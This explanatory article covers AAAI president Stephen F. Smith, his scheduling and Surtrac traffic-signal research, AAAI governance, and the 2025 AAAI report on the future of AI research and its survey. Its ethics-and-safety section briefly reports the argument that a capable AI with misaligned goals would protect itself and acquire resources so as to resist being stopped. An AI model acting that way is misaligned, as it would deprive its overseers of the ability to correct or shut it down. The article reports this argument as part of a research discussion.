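# Stephen F. Smith as AAAI President: His Research, the 2025 Future of AI Research Report, and AI Policy

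## Who Stephen Smith is and when he led AAAI

Stephen F. Smith is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that runs one of the largest conferences in its field. He studies automated planning and scheduling, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program works out what to do, in what order, and with which people or machines. AAAI's members elected him in 2022, and he took office in 2025, several months later than the society had announced.

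Smith's predecessor, Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, commissioned AAAI's report on the future of AI research and chaired the panel behind it. AAAI published the report in March 2025, at about the time Smith took over from her, and people often link it to his presidency. AAAI has published only some of the dates needed to determine what happened during his time in office.

### Career

Smith earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Westminster College and a master's and doctorate in computer science from the University of Pittsburgh, according to AAAI's 2022 announcement of his election. He is a research professor at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. *Stephen Smith*, a biography from about 2014 on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, lists him as director of the Robotics Institute's Intelligent Coordination and Logistics Laboratory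 and author or co-author of more than 250 technical articles.

His doctoral work was on genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and makes new candidates by recombining and slightly altering the better ones. In his 1980 thesis, *A Learning System Based on Genetic Adaptive Algorithms*, Smith used this procedure in a program named LS-1 to learn sets of if-then rules. Each member of LS-1's population was a complete set of rules, which the program scored on a task such as betting in draw poker. John Holland at the University of Michigan had built systems in which each member of the population was a single rule, so the system had to work out how much credit each rule deserved for a shared success. Smith's design avoids that problem but has to test a whole rule set every time. Researchers still call the two designs the Pittsburgh and Michigan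 approaches.

Smith still lists the learning of rule-based decision models from "payoff-based feedback" among his topics on his Carnegie Mellon University page. But he has spent most of his career on planning and scheduling. AAAI credits him with pioneering methods that search for a good schedule by reasoning about the constraints any valid schedule must meet. He has applied such methods in manufacturing, logistics and transport, including a system for controlling traffic signals. He describes the common thread in his work as the coordination of large systems with many actors. This focus differs somewhat from that of work on large language models (LLMs), the AI models trained on large amounts of text that now dominate public discussion of AI.

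Smith has also long helped run research organizations. He served on the first executive council of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, and was its program chair in 2006 and general chair in 2017. He was an elected councilor on AAAI's governing council from 2014 to 2017. He then chaired its Publications Committee at the request of Yolanda Gil, AAAI's president from 2018 to 2020, and oversaw the move of AAAI Press to new publishers. AAAI also made him a Fellow, an honor given to a small share of its members, and gave him its Robert S. Engelmore Memorial Lecture Award in 2018.

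Smith became president after working in research and in the society's administration. Rossi welcomed his election, citing his experience with publications and his long service. Smith called the election a great honor and said he was excited to "help AAAI steer the AI research enterprise forward". Neither mentioned regulation or the risks of AI, though one would not expect much on either in a press release about an election.

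### What AAAI does

AAAI was founded in 1979 and was called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence until 2007. Its first president was Allen Newell, and Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two other founders of the field, each held the office within the next few years. Under its bylaws, AAAI is a nonprofit corporation with scientific and educational purposes, which exists "to promote research in, and responsible use of, artificial intelligence". In its *AI Action Plan RFI Response* (2025), a submission to the US government, AAAI reported more than 8,000 members in universities, government and industry.

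AAAI's largest undertaking is its annual conference, which has grown very fast. AAAI received 30,948 submissions for the 2026 meeting in Singapore, about twice the 15,532 of the year before, and accepted roughly 17.5% of papers in the main track (AAAI, 2026). About 26,000 people served on the program committee that reviewed the submissions. About 10,000 people attended the meeting, according to Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), an interview with AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison. AAAI also holds smaller conferences and symposia on subjects such as AI ethics, social media and education. It publishes conference proceedings and *AI Magazine*, and gives awards for research, teaching and service.

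AAAI also gives advice, a less visible part of its work. Carnegie Mellon University's news item on Smith's election, *Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence Names Professor Steve Smith*, lists among the society's aims "guidance for research planners and funders" on the importance and potential of developments in AI. AAAI was already doing this in 1994, when it wrote a report on intelligent systems for ARPA, the US defense research agency. Under Gil, it drew up a 20-year roadmap for AI research, and the 2025 report continues this advisory work.

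### What the president can and cannot do

AAAI's president is its principal executive officer. Under the AAAI bylaws, the president supervises the society's business, presides at meetings of the members and the Executive Council, and may call special meetings of either. The president chooses the secretary-treasurer and may appoint the chairs of standing committees, with the Council's approval. The secretary-treasurer since 2019 has been David E. Smith, a different person from Stephen Smith. The president may also set up committees to study issues and make recommendations, with the consent of the Executive Committee. The Executive Committee consists of the four officers and helps manage daily operations.

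The Executive Council has final authority. Its sixteen voting seats belong to the president, the president-elect, the past president, the secretary-treasurer and twelve councilors whom the members elect. The chairs of six committees also sit on the Council, but they can vote only if they hold one of those seats. Decisions require a quorum and a majority of those present, and the president has no veto. The president can sign a contract only if the Council has authorized it. The Council can remove any officer for cause by a two-thirds vote.

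AAAI's tax status also limits what its president can do. As a charity under US law, the society may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying for or against legislation may not be a substantial part of its work. It can still answer a government's request for comments or publish a report on where research should go, but a president could not turn it into a campaign group for or against a particular AI law.

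The bylaws also list no power for the president alone to set AAAI's position on a scientific or political question. A president's remarks in an interview are therefore the president's own, unless AAAI has adopted them in some way. A document that AAAI issues while Smith is president is evidence of what the society was willing to publish under its name, but only weak evidence of Smith's own views.

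AAAI's policy work has its own chairs. In June 2025 AAAI listed Bart Selman of Cornell University, a former president, as chair for US initiatives and policy, and Rossi as chair for global AI initiatives and policy. By late November 2026 it listed Selman and Laura Hiatt of the Naval Research Laboratory for the US post and no longer listed the global post. Smith held neither position on either list, although as president he has a say in who fills them.

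### How one president follows another

AAAI members elect a president-elect, who serves two years in that role, then automatically becomes president for two years and past president for two more. Student members cannot vote. AAAI has used this six-year sequence since 1985 and says it provides some continuity despite the frequent change of presidents. The Nominating Committee may put forward a single candidate, and AAAI's announcement of Smith's election mentions no opponent.

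The president-elect has few fixed duties beyond those the president assigns, and stands in if the president or past president cannot act. The past president chairs the committees that nominate candidates and select Fellows, as well as a board for long-range planning. Rossi, as past president and awards chair, presented the society's awards at the opening of the January 2026 conference. The conference schedule listed Smith as "Current AAAI President" on a panel about the future of AI with four former presidents.

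### The dates of the handover

On 28 July 2022, AAAI announced that Smith would serve two years as president-elect, "beginning in July", and then two years as president. Rossi had become president that same month. On that timetable, Smith would have taken over in July 2024, and Carnegie Mellon University also gave 2024 as the year.

It did not happen then. AAAI's list of past officers gives Rossi's presidency as 2022 to 2025. She was still president when the society met in Philadelphia at the end of February 2025, where the program from AAAI (2025) has her giving the presidential address on 1 March. Six days later, Lucy Smith's (2025) AIhub news item *Report on the future of AI research* described Rossi as the "outgoing" president at that conference. The earliest dated AAAI statement to name Stephen Smith as president appears to be a press release of 16 May 2025, in which AAAI (2025) announced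 a trial of AI-written reviews for conference papers.

The change therefore came between 1 March and 16 May 2025. AAAI's announcements, officer lists and conference programs for the period do not give the exact date. Under the bylaws, newly elected officers take office at the end of the annual meeting of members, which takes place during the annual conference. In 2025 that meeting ran from 5:45 to 6:30 p.m. on 1 March, straight after Rossi's address and a session on her panel's report. If AAAI followed this rule, Smith became president when the meeting closed. It may not have, since in 2022 it installed its new officers and councilors at a Council meeting in July.

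AAAI has not publicly explained the delay either. It seems to have affected the whole governing body, because the councilors' terms moved as well. Councilors serve three years, so those elected in 2021 should have left in 2024, but AAAI's list of past councilors has no entries for that year, and the next group left in 2025. The four elected alongside Smith in July 2022 should have left in 2025, but in June of that year AAAI showed them as serving "through 2026".

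The most likely explanation is that AAAI moved the handover from July to the winter conference. This would have lengthened everyone's term by some months and brought practice into line with the bylaws. A dispute over the presidency or some difficulty for Smith would not explain the councilors' terms. The only other exception to the two-year pattern since 1985 was Martha Pollack, who was president from 2009 to 2010.

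The delay helps explain why people associate the 2025 report with the wrong president. The panel worked from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025. That would have been Smith's first year in office under the original timetable, but Rossi was president for nearly all of it. Association Adviser quotes Ellison as saying that Rossi "spearheaded" the report during her term.

The end date of Smith's term is also uncertain. AAAI's list of officers and councilors in late November 2026 still showed him as president, with Rossi as past president and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University as president-elect, a position Wooldridge had held since at least June 2025. The list gave end dates for councilors but not for officers. A two-year term from March 2025 would end at the annual meeting in early 2027, if AAAI keeps its two-year rule and the conference's winter date. Wooldridge would then become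 president, and Smith would serve two years as past president.

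## Smith's research on scheduling and traffic signals

Smith studies scheduling problems in which many tasks need the same machine, vehicle or stretch of road, and someone has to decide which goes first. He was working on factory scheduling by 1983, and three decades later his group was using related ideas to run traffic lights in Pittsburgh.

His usual method, constraint-based scheduling, starts from the limits a schedule must meet, such as a delivery date or a milling machine's capacity of one part at a time. Programs need a shortcut like this because they cannot check every possible schedule. If ten orders must each pass through the same five machines, each machine can take them in 3,628,800 sequences. *ISIS* (Fox, Allen and colleagues, 1983) gives the total number of possible schedules as about 10³², and real factories have far more than ten orders.

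### The ISIS factory scheduler

Smith wrote that report with Mark Fox and two others. It describes a program for scheduling a plant that made steam turbine blades. Fox and the other two had published on the approach in 1982, and Fox also wrote his doctoral thesis on it. Smith worked on how the program should handle constraints that change over time, such as the number of shifts the plant runs. Fox and Smith (1984) then presented the system in the journal *Expert Systems*, in an article also titled *ISIS*.

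The researchers began by watching how the plant made its schedules. They found that the human scheduler spent only 10% to 20% of his time scheduling. He spent the rest talking to people in other departments to find out what else he had to take into account, such as a broken machine, a missing tool, or a supervisor who preferred one grinder to another. Most commercial scheduling programs of the time considered little beyond capacity and due dates.

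ISIS was meant to handle all of these constraints. Some were physical, such as the length of blade a machine could hold. Others were goals or preferences, which often conflicted, since meeting a due date might require a more expensive machine. ISIS therefore stored the ways each constraint could be relaxed and scored each alternative from 0 (not allowed) through 1 (indifferent) to 2 (ideal). It rated a schedule by averaging these scores, giving more weight to more important constraints. For example, if a due date counts twice as much as a machine preference, a schedule that is slightly late (0.8) but uses the preferred machine (2) is rated (2 × 0.8 + 2) / 3 = 1.2. ISIS accepted any schedule rated above 1, so it would accept this one.

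The program scheduled one order at a time, most urgent first. It estimated the earliest and latest times for each of the order's operations, given what it had already booked. It then built detailed schedules step by step, keeping only a fixed number of the best partial schedules at each step, and reserved the machines.

In tests on 85 orders, the first version of ISIS delivered 68 late and took 903 days to complete them all. That version lacked the step that estimated times from capacity, so it did not predict a bottleneck where workers straightened the finished blades. The best version included that step and a more flexible way of reserving machines. It cut the number of late orders to 14 and the total time to about 566 days. The tests compared ISIS only with earlier versions of itself, not with the plant's own scheduler.

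### The slack test

A decade later Smith took up a narrower problem with Cheng-Chung Cheng, also at Carnegie Mellon. Here deadlines cannot bend, and the program only has to find a schedule that meets all of them. Most researchers had treated this as a matter of choosing a start time for every task. Smith and Cheng (1993) instead had the program choose an order for each pair of tasks that need the same machine, and they used a very simple quantity to guide it. For two tasks i and j:

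slack(i before j) = latest finish of j − earliest start of i − both durations

The slack is the time left over if task i goes first and task j follows. Suppose i can start at time 0, takes 4 hours and must end by hour 10, while j can start at hour 2, takes 5 hours and must end by hour 9. Putting i first gives a slack of 9 − 0 − 9 = 0, which is just enough. Putting j first gives 10 − 2 − 9 = −1, so i would finish an hour late. Task i must therefore go before j, whatever else is in the schedule.

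The program then calculates that task j now cannot start before hour 4 and task i must end by hour 4. These tighter limits may settle the order of other pairs, on this machine or on others. If both slacks for some pair are negative, no valid schedule exists under the choices made so far. The French researchers Erschler, Roubellat and Vernhes had worked out these rules in the 1970s.

Smith and Cheng contributed a method for cases where both orders are still possible and the rules don't determine which to use. Their program first settles the pair with the smallest slack in the whole problem, because a tight decision is likely to become impossible if it is delayed. It picks whichever order leaves more slack.

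Smith and Cheng tested the slack method on 60 randomly generated problems, each with ten jobs of five operations. Their program solved 56 without reversing a decision. Two other, more elaborate programs, which forecast the demand for each machine over time, had each solved all 60 in their best versions, but they took an average of 128 and 78 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for the slack method. Part of that gap comes from the programming language, since Smith and Cheng wrote their program in C and the others ran in Lisp, which is usually slower. That difference is unlikely to explain a factor of several hundred.

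Smith and Cheng then revised the rule to account for the larger slack in each pair of tasks, which the basic rule ignored when choosing which pair to settle first. If one pair has slacks of 20 and 3 and another has slacks of 5 and 5, the basic rule settles the first pair first because 3 is the smallest number, even though that pair has one very comfortable option and the other has none. The revised rule divides each slack by a root of the ratio between the smaller and the larger. With a square root, the first pair's smallest slack rises from 3 to about 7.7 while the second pair's stays at 5, so the second pair goes first. The square-root version solved 58 problems, and a version that combined a square root and a cube root solved all 60, in 0.3 seconds on average. Smith and Cheng chose that combination by trial on the same 60 problems, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks.

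Fixing only the order of tasks also leaves some room for them to shift when one runs late, whereas a program that fixes every start time produces a single schedule that may fail as soon as that happens. The Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Partial Order Scheduling Procedures* describes a project in which Smith's group developed this idea further.

### "Is Scheduling a Solved Problem?"

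By the early 2000s, Smith had heard people say several times that scheduling was a solved problem and that research money should go elsewhere. He disagreed, first in a 2001 workshop version of *Is Scheduling a Solved Problem?* and then in the 2003 essay (Smith, 2003). Kendall, Burke and colleagues (2005) reprinted the 2003 essay in *Multidisciplinary Scheduling*, a volume of conference papers.

Smith concedes that programs could by then handle tens of thousands of activities and hundreds of resources, and that one had coordinated almost 20,000 activities on an aircraft's processors. The field, he writes, "has become a victim of its own success". But he objects that these results come from treating scheduling as a fixed problem, when in most workplaces machines fail and new orders arrive. A program that simply computes a fresh schedule each time causes new problems, because people have already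 started acting on the old one. Smith thought researchers still understood little about how to balance the quality of a schedule against its stability.

Smith also argued that much of the work of scheduling is deciding what the constraints should be. Customers and managers negotiate over deadlines and capacity, and he thought it unreasonable to expect a program to take over that process entirely. He wanted programs that could explain a conflict between constraints and let people choose what to give up.

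Smith had an interest in the answer because he was defending his own field's funding, but his case is still good. The scheduler at the turbine plant spent most of his day finding out what the constraints were, which is the problem Smith says the mathematical successes leave out. The essay does not show, however, that more research on scheduling, rather than better databases or better management, would solve it.

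Smith's later work centered on one of the open problems in the essay, how to get good overall results from local decisions. He called this problem "significant and ill-understood". It arises in what he calls self-scheduling systems, where each machine or vehicle has its own program that makes decisions as they come up and deals with those nearby, and no central program makes the plan. These systems are simple and hard to break, but they don't guarantee a good overall result, and Smith cites work showing that even very simple ones can behave chaotically.

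### How Surtrac works

Surtrac, short for Scalable Urban Traffic Control, is a traffic signal system from Smith's group in which each intersection continually plans its own green times. Xiao-Feng Xie, then a researcher at the Robotics Institute, was the first author of the two main papers on its algorithm, and Smith co-authored both.

Many traffic lights follow timing plans that engineers worked out from past traffic counts. More responsive systems existed before Surtrac, but they had trouble looking far enough ahead. They divided the next minute or two into short steps and considered at each step whether to change the light, so every extra step multiplied the possibilities. Xie, Smith and colleagues (2012) note in *Schedule-driven intersection control* that one such method became unworkable at just 15 steps.

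Surtrac avoids this by treating the intersection as a machine and groups of cars as the jobs that need it. Cameras or other sensors detect approaching vehicles. The program groups cars that are close together into clusters, and counts cars as part of a waiting line if they will reach the line before it clears. It then searches for the order of clusters that gives the least total delay. A cluster's delay is its number of cars multiplied by the time between its arrival and when it starts to move through.

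In a hypothetical case, the light is green for 6 cars that need 12 seconds to get through, while 2 cars that need 4 seconds wait on the cross street. Each change of the light takes 5 seconds.

- If the 6 cars go first, they do not wait at all. The 2 cars start after 12 + 5 = 17 seconds, so the total delay is 2 × 17 = 34 car-seconds.
- If the 2 cars go first, they start after 5 seconds, which costs 10 car-seconds. The 6 cars start after 5 + 4 + 5 = 14 seconds, which costs 84, so the total is 94.

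Surtrac would keep the light green. If the 6 cars were still 20 seconds away, however, the light could change, let the 2 cars through and change back after 14 seconds, before the larger group arrived. The total delay would be 10 car-seconds, compared with 74 for holding the green. The sensors and look-ahead matter because the right choice depends on knowing what traffic is coming.

The search gets harder with more clusters. If each of two streets has ten, there are 184,756 ways to interleave them without letting any car pass the one in front. In *Schedule-Driven Coordination for Real-Time Traffic Network Control*, Xie, Smith and Barlow avoid trying them all by comparing partial schedules that have let the same clusters through and ended on the same street. The program keeps the one with less delay and drops the other. By their formula, this takes at most 484 steps in the example. The result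 is near-optimal but not always the best, because the program may drop a partial schedule that had slightly more delay but finished sooner, leaving more time for the cars behind.

The program then carries out only the beginning of its schedule, either extending the current green a little or moving to the next one. The ordinary signal controller still enforces the yellow light and the minimum and maximum green times. Surtrac also uses recent turning patterns to estimate which cars will leave by which road and when. It sends this forecast to the next intersections, which add these cars to their own plans. The cycle repeats as often as once a second.

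An intersection exchanges messages only with its direct neighbors, but information travels further because each intersection's forecast builds on its neighbors' forecasts. This is Surtrac's partial answer to the problem in Smith's essay. Neighboring intersections can keep revising their plans in response to each other, which the developers call "nervousness", and a short street can fill up and block the intersection behind it. Surtrac has additional rules for both situations. In simulations of two road networks, cars waited less on average under Surtrac than under several alternatives, though the method doesn't guarantee the best result for a whole city.

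### The East Liberty trial

The first real test began in June 2012 at nine intersections in East Liberty, a Pittsburgh neighborhood where redevelopment had changed the traffic. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. Eight intersections had rush-hour timing plans that engineers had optimized by computer and installed in early 2011. At other times, these lights responded to the cars at their own sensors. The ninth intersection had a single fixed plan.

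The developers evaluated Surtrac themselves by driving 12 busy routes through the area while a phone app recorded their position. They made 13 rounds under the old signals in March 2012 and 13 under Surtrac in June, then weighted the results by the traffic on each route.

| Period | Travel time | Number of stops | Waiting time | Estimated emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | −30% | −29% | −48% | −24% |
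| Midday | −33% | −53% | −50% | −29% |
| Evening rush | −23% | −9% | −36% | −18% |
| Evening | −18% | −35% | −28% | −14% |
| Overall | −26% | −31% | −41% | −21% |

Smith and colleagues calculated emissions from estimated fuel use, using a standard model for the fuel estimates, rather than measuring emissions directly. They projected a reduction of 588 metric tons a year. The averages improved, but in three of the four periods, four of the 12 routes got worse on at least one measure. In the evening rush, two of those four got worse only in the number of stops.

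The paper says that these results "convincingly demonstrate" the system's effectiveness, which is a little strong. Three or four rounds per period is a small sample, and the developers had no similar neighborhood with unchanged signals for comparison. The old timing plans were more than a year old in an area where traffic was changing, so updated ordinary plans might have produced some of the same gain. However, traffic was about 5% heavier in June than in March, which should have put Surtrac at a disadvantage. Surtrac seems very likely to have improved traffic flow, but the size of the improvement is less certain.

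The figures of 40% less waiting and 20% lower emissions have since appeared in many descriptions of Surtrac, including government ones. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Real-Time Adaptive Traffic Signal Control for Urban Road Networks* (2013) summarizes Carnegie Mellon's own report on the pilot and does not add an independent measurement.

### Expansion and the problem of pedestrians

After the trial, the developers added nine more intersections to Surtrac and planned to reach 49 by early 2015, according to *Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments*. The network later reached 50, and the U.S. Department of Transportation helped pay for further work. In May 2022 Pittsburgh was extending the system to eight major corridors it calls "Smart Spines", according to Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022). Carnegie Mellon applied for a patent on the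 method, naming Smith, Barlow and Xie as inventors. Members of the team formed Rapid Flow Technologies to sell Surtrac to other cities, and the Canadian traffic-technology firm Miovision later bought the company.

The researchers kept changing the system as it spread. *Coping with real world challenges in real time urban traffic control* (Xie, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes how they used data from the streets to make it more stable. *Cooperative Schedule-Driven Intersection Control with Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Smith and Goldstein, 2019) describes a program that controls the lights and also tells approaching vehicles by radio to speed up or slow down, so that a group arrives when the signal can serve it with less delay.

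A neighborhood may not feel less congested after its signals improve. When the local news outlet TribLive covered the expansion, a shop employee on one of East Liberty's main streets said that rush hour was "a lot worse". He did not clearly blame the signals, and the redevelopment was bringing in more traffic.

A more basic objection is that the schedule in the pilot minimized only vehicle delay, so a person waiting at the curb added nothing to the total. In the invented case above, suppose that 20 people are waiting alongside the 2 cars and need 15 seconds to cross. If each person counted as much as a car, letting the 6 cars go first would cause 374 seconds of total waiting, and changing the light at once would cause 260. A system that counts only cars would still hold the green for the 6 cars. Cities can cap the wait by setting a maximum green time, but the schedule would still give pedestrians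 no weight.

In their 2013 paper, Surtrac's developers listed faster service for pedestrians who request a crossing and priority for buses among the improvements under way. Smith's Carnegie Mellon University page, written when Surtrac controlled 50 intersections, still describes planning for pedestrians, buses and cyclists as a current research direction.

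## The 2025 report on the future of AI research and its survey

AAAI (2025) published *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a 17-chapter report that covers much more of AI than planning and scheduling. Francesca Rossi chose 24 experienced researchers to work on it with her, and 15 other people contributed to individual chapters. Smith is not among the listed panel members or contributors, although people often link the report to his presidency.

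### The panel and its report

The panel worked mostly online, with a monthly call for everyone and a full-day meeting in January 2025. Its members included Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman, both former AAAI presidents, and Michael Wooldridge, now president-elect. Two of Smith's colleagues at Carnegie Mellon took part, Vincent Conitzer as a panel member and Fei Fang as a contributor.

Each chapter covers its topic's history, current trends and open problems, then summarizes the survey answers. Topics include reasoning, agents, evaluation, hardware, sustainability, geopolitics and the role of universities. Rossi writes that the panel kept the report non-technical so that policy makers, funders and the media could use it. A note after her introduction describes the findings as the panel members' opinions, so they are not AAAI policy or evidence of Smith's views.

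The chapter on reasoning is the closest to Smith's field. Its chairs contrast the plausible reasoning of LLMs, which is often right but not guaranteed to be, with formal reasoning, whose conclusions must be true if the starting facts are. Constraint-based scheduling uses formal reasoning. The chairs note that formal methods are "considerably less in vogue", although engineers rely on them to check computer hardware and allocate resources, and they want researchers to combine the two kinds of reasoning. Only 37.4% of respondents to this part of the survey thought that reasoning requires guaranteed correct results. Smith had complained in 2003 that people wrongly considered scheduling a solved problem. Like him, the chairs were defending methods they work on themselves.

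In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then AAAI's president, commissioned an earlier presidential panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Selman. AAAI asked that panel to consider when major successes in AI might come, including machines that match or surpass human abilities, and what challenges they would create for society. Horvitz and Selman also served on the 2025 panel. But Rossi's panel gave human-level AI one chapter out of 17 and spent most of the others on existing research problems.

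### Who answered the survey

Rossi wanted to include the opinion of "the entire AAAI community", so AAAI's staff prepared and sent out a questionnaire. It received 475 responses, about 20% of them from students. About 67% of respondents gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a corporate research group. North America accounted for 53%, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%. Even if every respondent belonged to AAAI, they would make up only about 6% of its members. University respondents also far outnumbered corporate ones, although companies build the largest AI models.

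At about the same time, the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which represents US computing researchers, gathered views through roundtable discussions at AAAI's 2025 conference and afterward. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) describes the two efforts as complementary.

The survey's main weakness is that respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% of them answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on public perceptions of AI, and 31% those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). The embodied AI chapter and the chapter on public perceptions, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, both warn about this self-selection.

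People tend to pick the topics they work on or care about, so some of the results are nearly circular. When a chapter reports that most respondents found its topic relevant to their research, that result mostly reflects who chose to answer.

### Ethics and safety

Conitzer and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. They argue against a common division in which "AI ethics" researchers deal with present harms, such as unfair discrimination, and "AI safety" researchers deal with future ones, such as human extinction. They point out that a self-driving car that might hit a pedestrian is a safety problem today, and that building an AI system with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be morally wrong. A recommendation system that gradually leads people to believe conspiracy theories raises both ethical and safety concerns.

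They trace the split to the field's history. AI went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much, and academics learned to avoid speculating about the future. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead. One community then formed around long-term risk. Its central argument is that people find it very hard to specify what they want, so a highly capable AI system would probably pursue goals that differ from ours. Almost any goal would also give the system a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, which would make it harder to stop.

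A second community formed around immediate harms. Some of its members suspect that companies talk about extreme outcomes to make their products seem important and to distract from harm they are already causing. Conitzer and Russell wonder whether a company benefits from the idea that its technology will end humanity, but they agree that immediate harms deserve attention.

The chapter then argues that recent progress has brought the two sets of concerns together. Familiar problems have become worse. For example, scammers can now use AI to change their faces during a live video call. Questions that once seemed futuristic have become practical, since developers now steer models with principles written in plain English, though the chapter calls current methods "extremely brittle". When researchers reversed the sign of the objective in a program designed to avoid toxic molecules, it generated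 highly toxic ones. This was an immediate danger, and it also illustrates the long-term worry that a capable system will pursue whatever objective it has.

These examples are good evidence that the two communities study overlapping problems, but they do not show that both need the same methods or that funding one helps the other. The chapter leaves open how many of the problems a single approach could solve.

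The survey answers on this topic included the following. The last column is an estimate based on 160 answers.

| Answer | Share | Estimated number of people |
|---|---|---|
| The topic is relevant or very relevant to my research | 67.5% | 108 |
| Misinformation is a pressing ethical challenge | 75% | 120 |
| Privacy is a pressing ethical challenge | 58.75% | 94 |
| Technical research is a key strategy for safety | 71.88% | 115 |
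| Education is a key strategy for safety | 74.38% | 119 |
| Regulation is a key strategy for safety | 60.62% | 97 |
| The two communities should coordinate more closely | 55.63% | 89 |

AAAI does not say how many people answered these questions, but it was probably about 160, or a third of the 475. Ten of the chapter's 12 percentages match a whole number of people out of 160, after rounding. For example, 115 out of 160 is 71.875%, which rounds to 71.88%. The other two percentages fit 159 answers. A third is also similar to the known shares for embodied AI and public perceptions.

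On this estimate, the 97 people who backed regulation were a clear majority of those who answered but only 20% of all respondents. Those who did not answer may agree or disagree. Respondents could also choose several strategies, and backing "regulation" in general does not mean backing a particular law. In written comments, some wanted legal accountability and enforceable safety standards, while others thought regulation was ineffective because nobody upholds existing standards. The chapter describes a "growing consensus" in the answers, but a single survey cannot show whether agreement has increased over time.

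### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research contributed to the report's chapter on AGI. According to the chapter, as described in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the field has no formal definition of AGI or agreed tests for it. The chapter also lists weaknesses of the AI systems of early 2025, which struggled with long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not keep learning from experience, and lacked the structured memory of past events that people have.

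These gaps matter for the debate about scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If a model stops learning when its training ends, a larger model trained the same way will too. Scaling might still help with planning or causal reasoning, because models may already have these abilities in a weaker form.

Russell made a more specific argument in an interview for Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. He described current models as large "feedforward circuits", in which information passes once through a fixed series of steps. He thinks such circuits represent some concepts so inefficiently that they must be enormous, need vast amounts of data and still have gaps. He gave the example of superhuman Go programs that lose to ordinary players who exploit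 their blind spots. The argument applies less directly to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and read them back. They run the circuit thousands of times on one problem, so the limits of a single pass may not apply to the whole system.

The best-known result of the survey is that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Three other results concern what researchers should do:

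- 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23% chose the reverse, according to van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.
- 82% thought that if private companies develop AGI, it should be publicly owned, as TechSpot reported. The Decoder wrote "publicly controlled", which could mean something much weaker, such as government oversight of a private company.
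- 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms are in place.

The 77% and 23% add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to pick one option, and many who chose the first may still want AGI. The 70% may also combine different views. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the majority as people who either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. Those who doubted enforcement might still be very worried about AGI.

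Answers about AGI also depend heavily on the definition. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 explainer from an organization that tests AI models, includes definitions based on human-level ability, economically valuable work, and $100 billion in profits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a larger survey of AI researchers from 2023, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. IBM's *Beyond big models* quotes Rossi as saying that "different people mean different things" by AGI, and that AI should augment human intelligence rather than replace it.

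### How the press reported it

The Live Science headline went well beyond what respondents said. They judged whether scaling was likely to produce AGI, and a method that is unlikely to do that alone can still be an important part of a system that does. About a quarter of those who answered chose neither of the "unlikely" options. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* similarly changed "unlikely" to a claim that scaling "will not be sufficient". RTInsights found "cautious optimism" in the same survey.

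ELLIS Alicante's *AI researchers doubt current models will lead to achieving human intelligence* (2025), a version of an article from the newspaper El País, has a more accurate headline. But, like TechSpot, Live Science and Gizmodo, it applies the 76% to all 475 respondents, which is probably wrong because respondents chose their topics. If between 31% and 55% of respondents answered the AGI questions, as they did the embodied AI and reasoning questions, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people. A random sample of that size would still give a fairly precise result. The larger problem is that those who chose the AGI questions may think differently about AGI from those who didn't, and it's hard to know in which direction.

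Gizmodo also misread a figure on hype. In the chapter on public perceptions, 90% of those who answered thought a mismatch between perception and reality was hindering research. The 90% is made up of 74% who thought hype was driving the direction of research, 12% who thought theoretical work was suffering, and 4% who thought fewer students were interested in academic research. Gizmodo reported the 74% as a share of the 90%, when it is a share of everyone who answered.

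The chapter itself over-interprets a related answer. 79% of respondents disagreed that current perceptions of AI match reality, and the chapter concludes that they thought AI was overblown. But some could have disagreed because they thought people underestimate AI. Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia, who chaired the chapter on factuality and trustworthiness, told Gizmodo that most of the public and most scientists, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems.

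Rossi and the panel members have continued to discuss the report in public. AAAI held a webinar on AGI on 16 June 2025, with Russell, Horvitz and Holger Hoos as speakers and Rossi as moderator, according to UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence 6/16* (2025). That December, AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presented the first of a series of video discussions about the report, featuring the same four people. A second video, on perception and reality, followed in January 2026. Smith moderated a separate panel at AAAI's conference that month.

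### The scaling result and progress since

AI has improved very quickly since the survey. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress clearly sped up on several measures of what models can do, and the speedup seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

Some of the 2025 coverage is therefore outdated. TechSpot wrote that the performance of leading models had "plateaued". Live Science cited GPT-5's absence as a sign of trouble, but OpenAI released the model that August.

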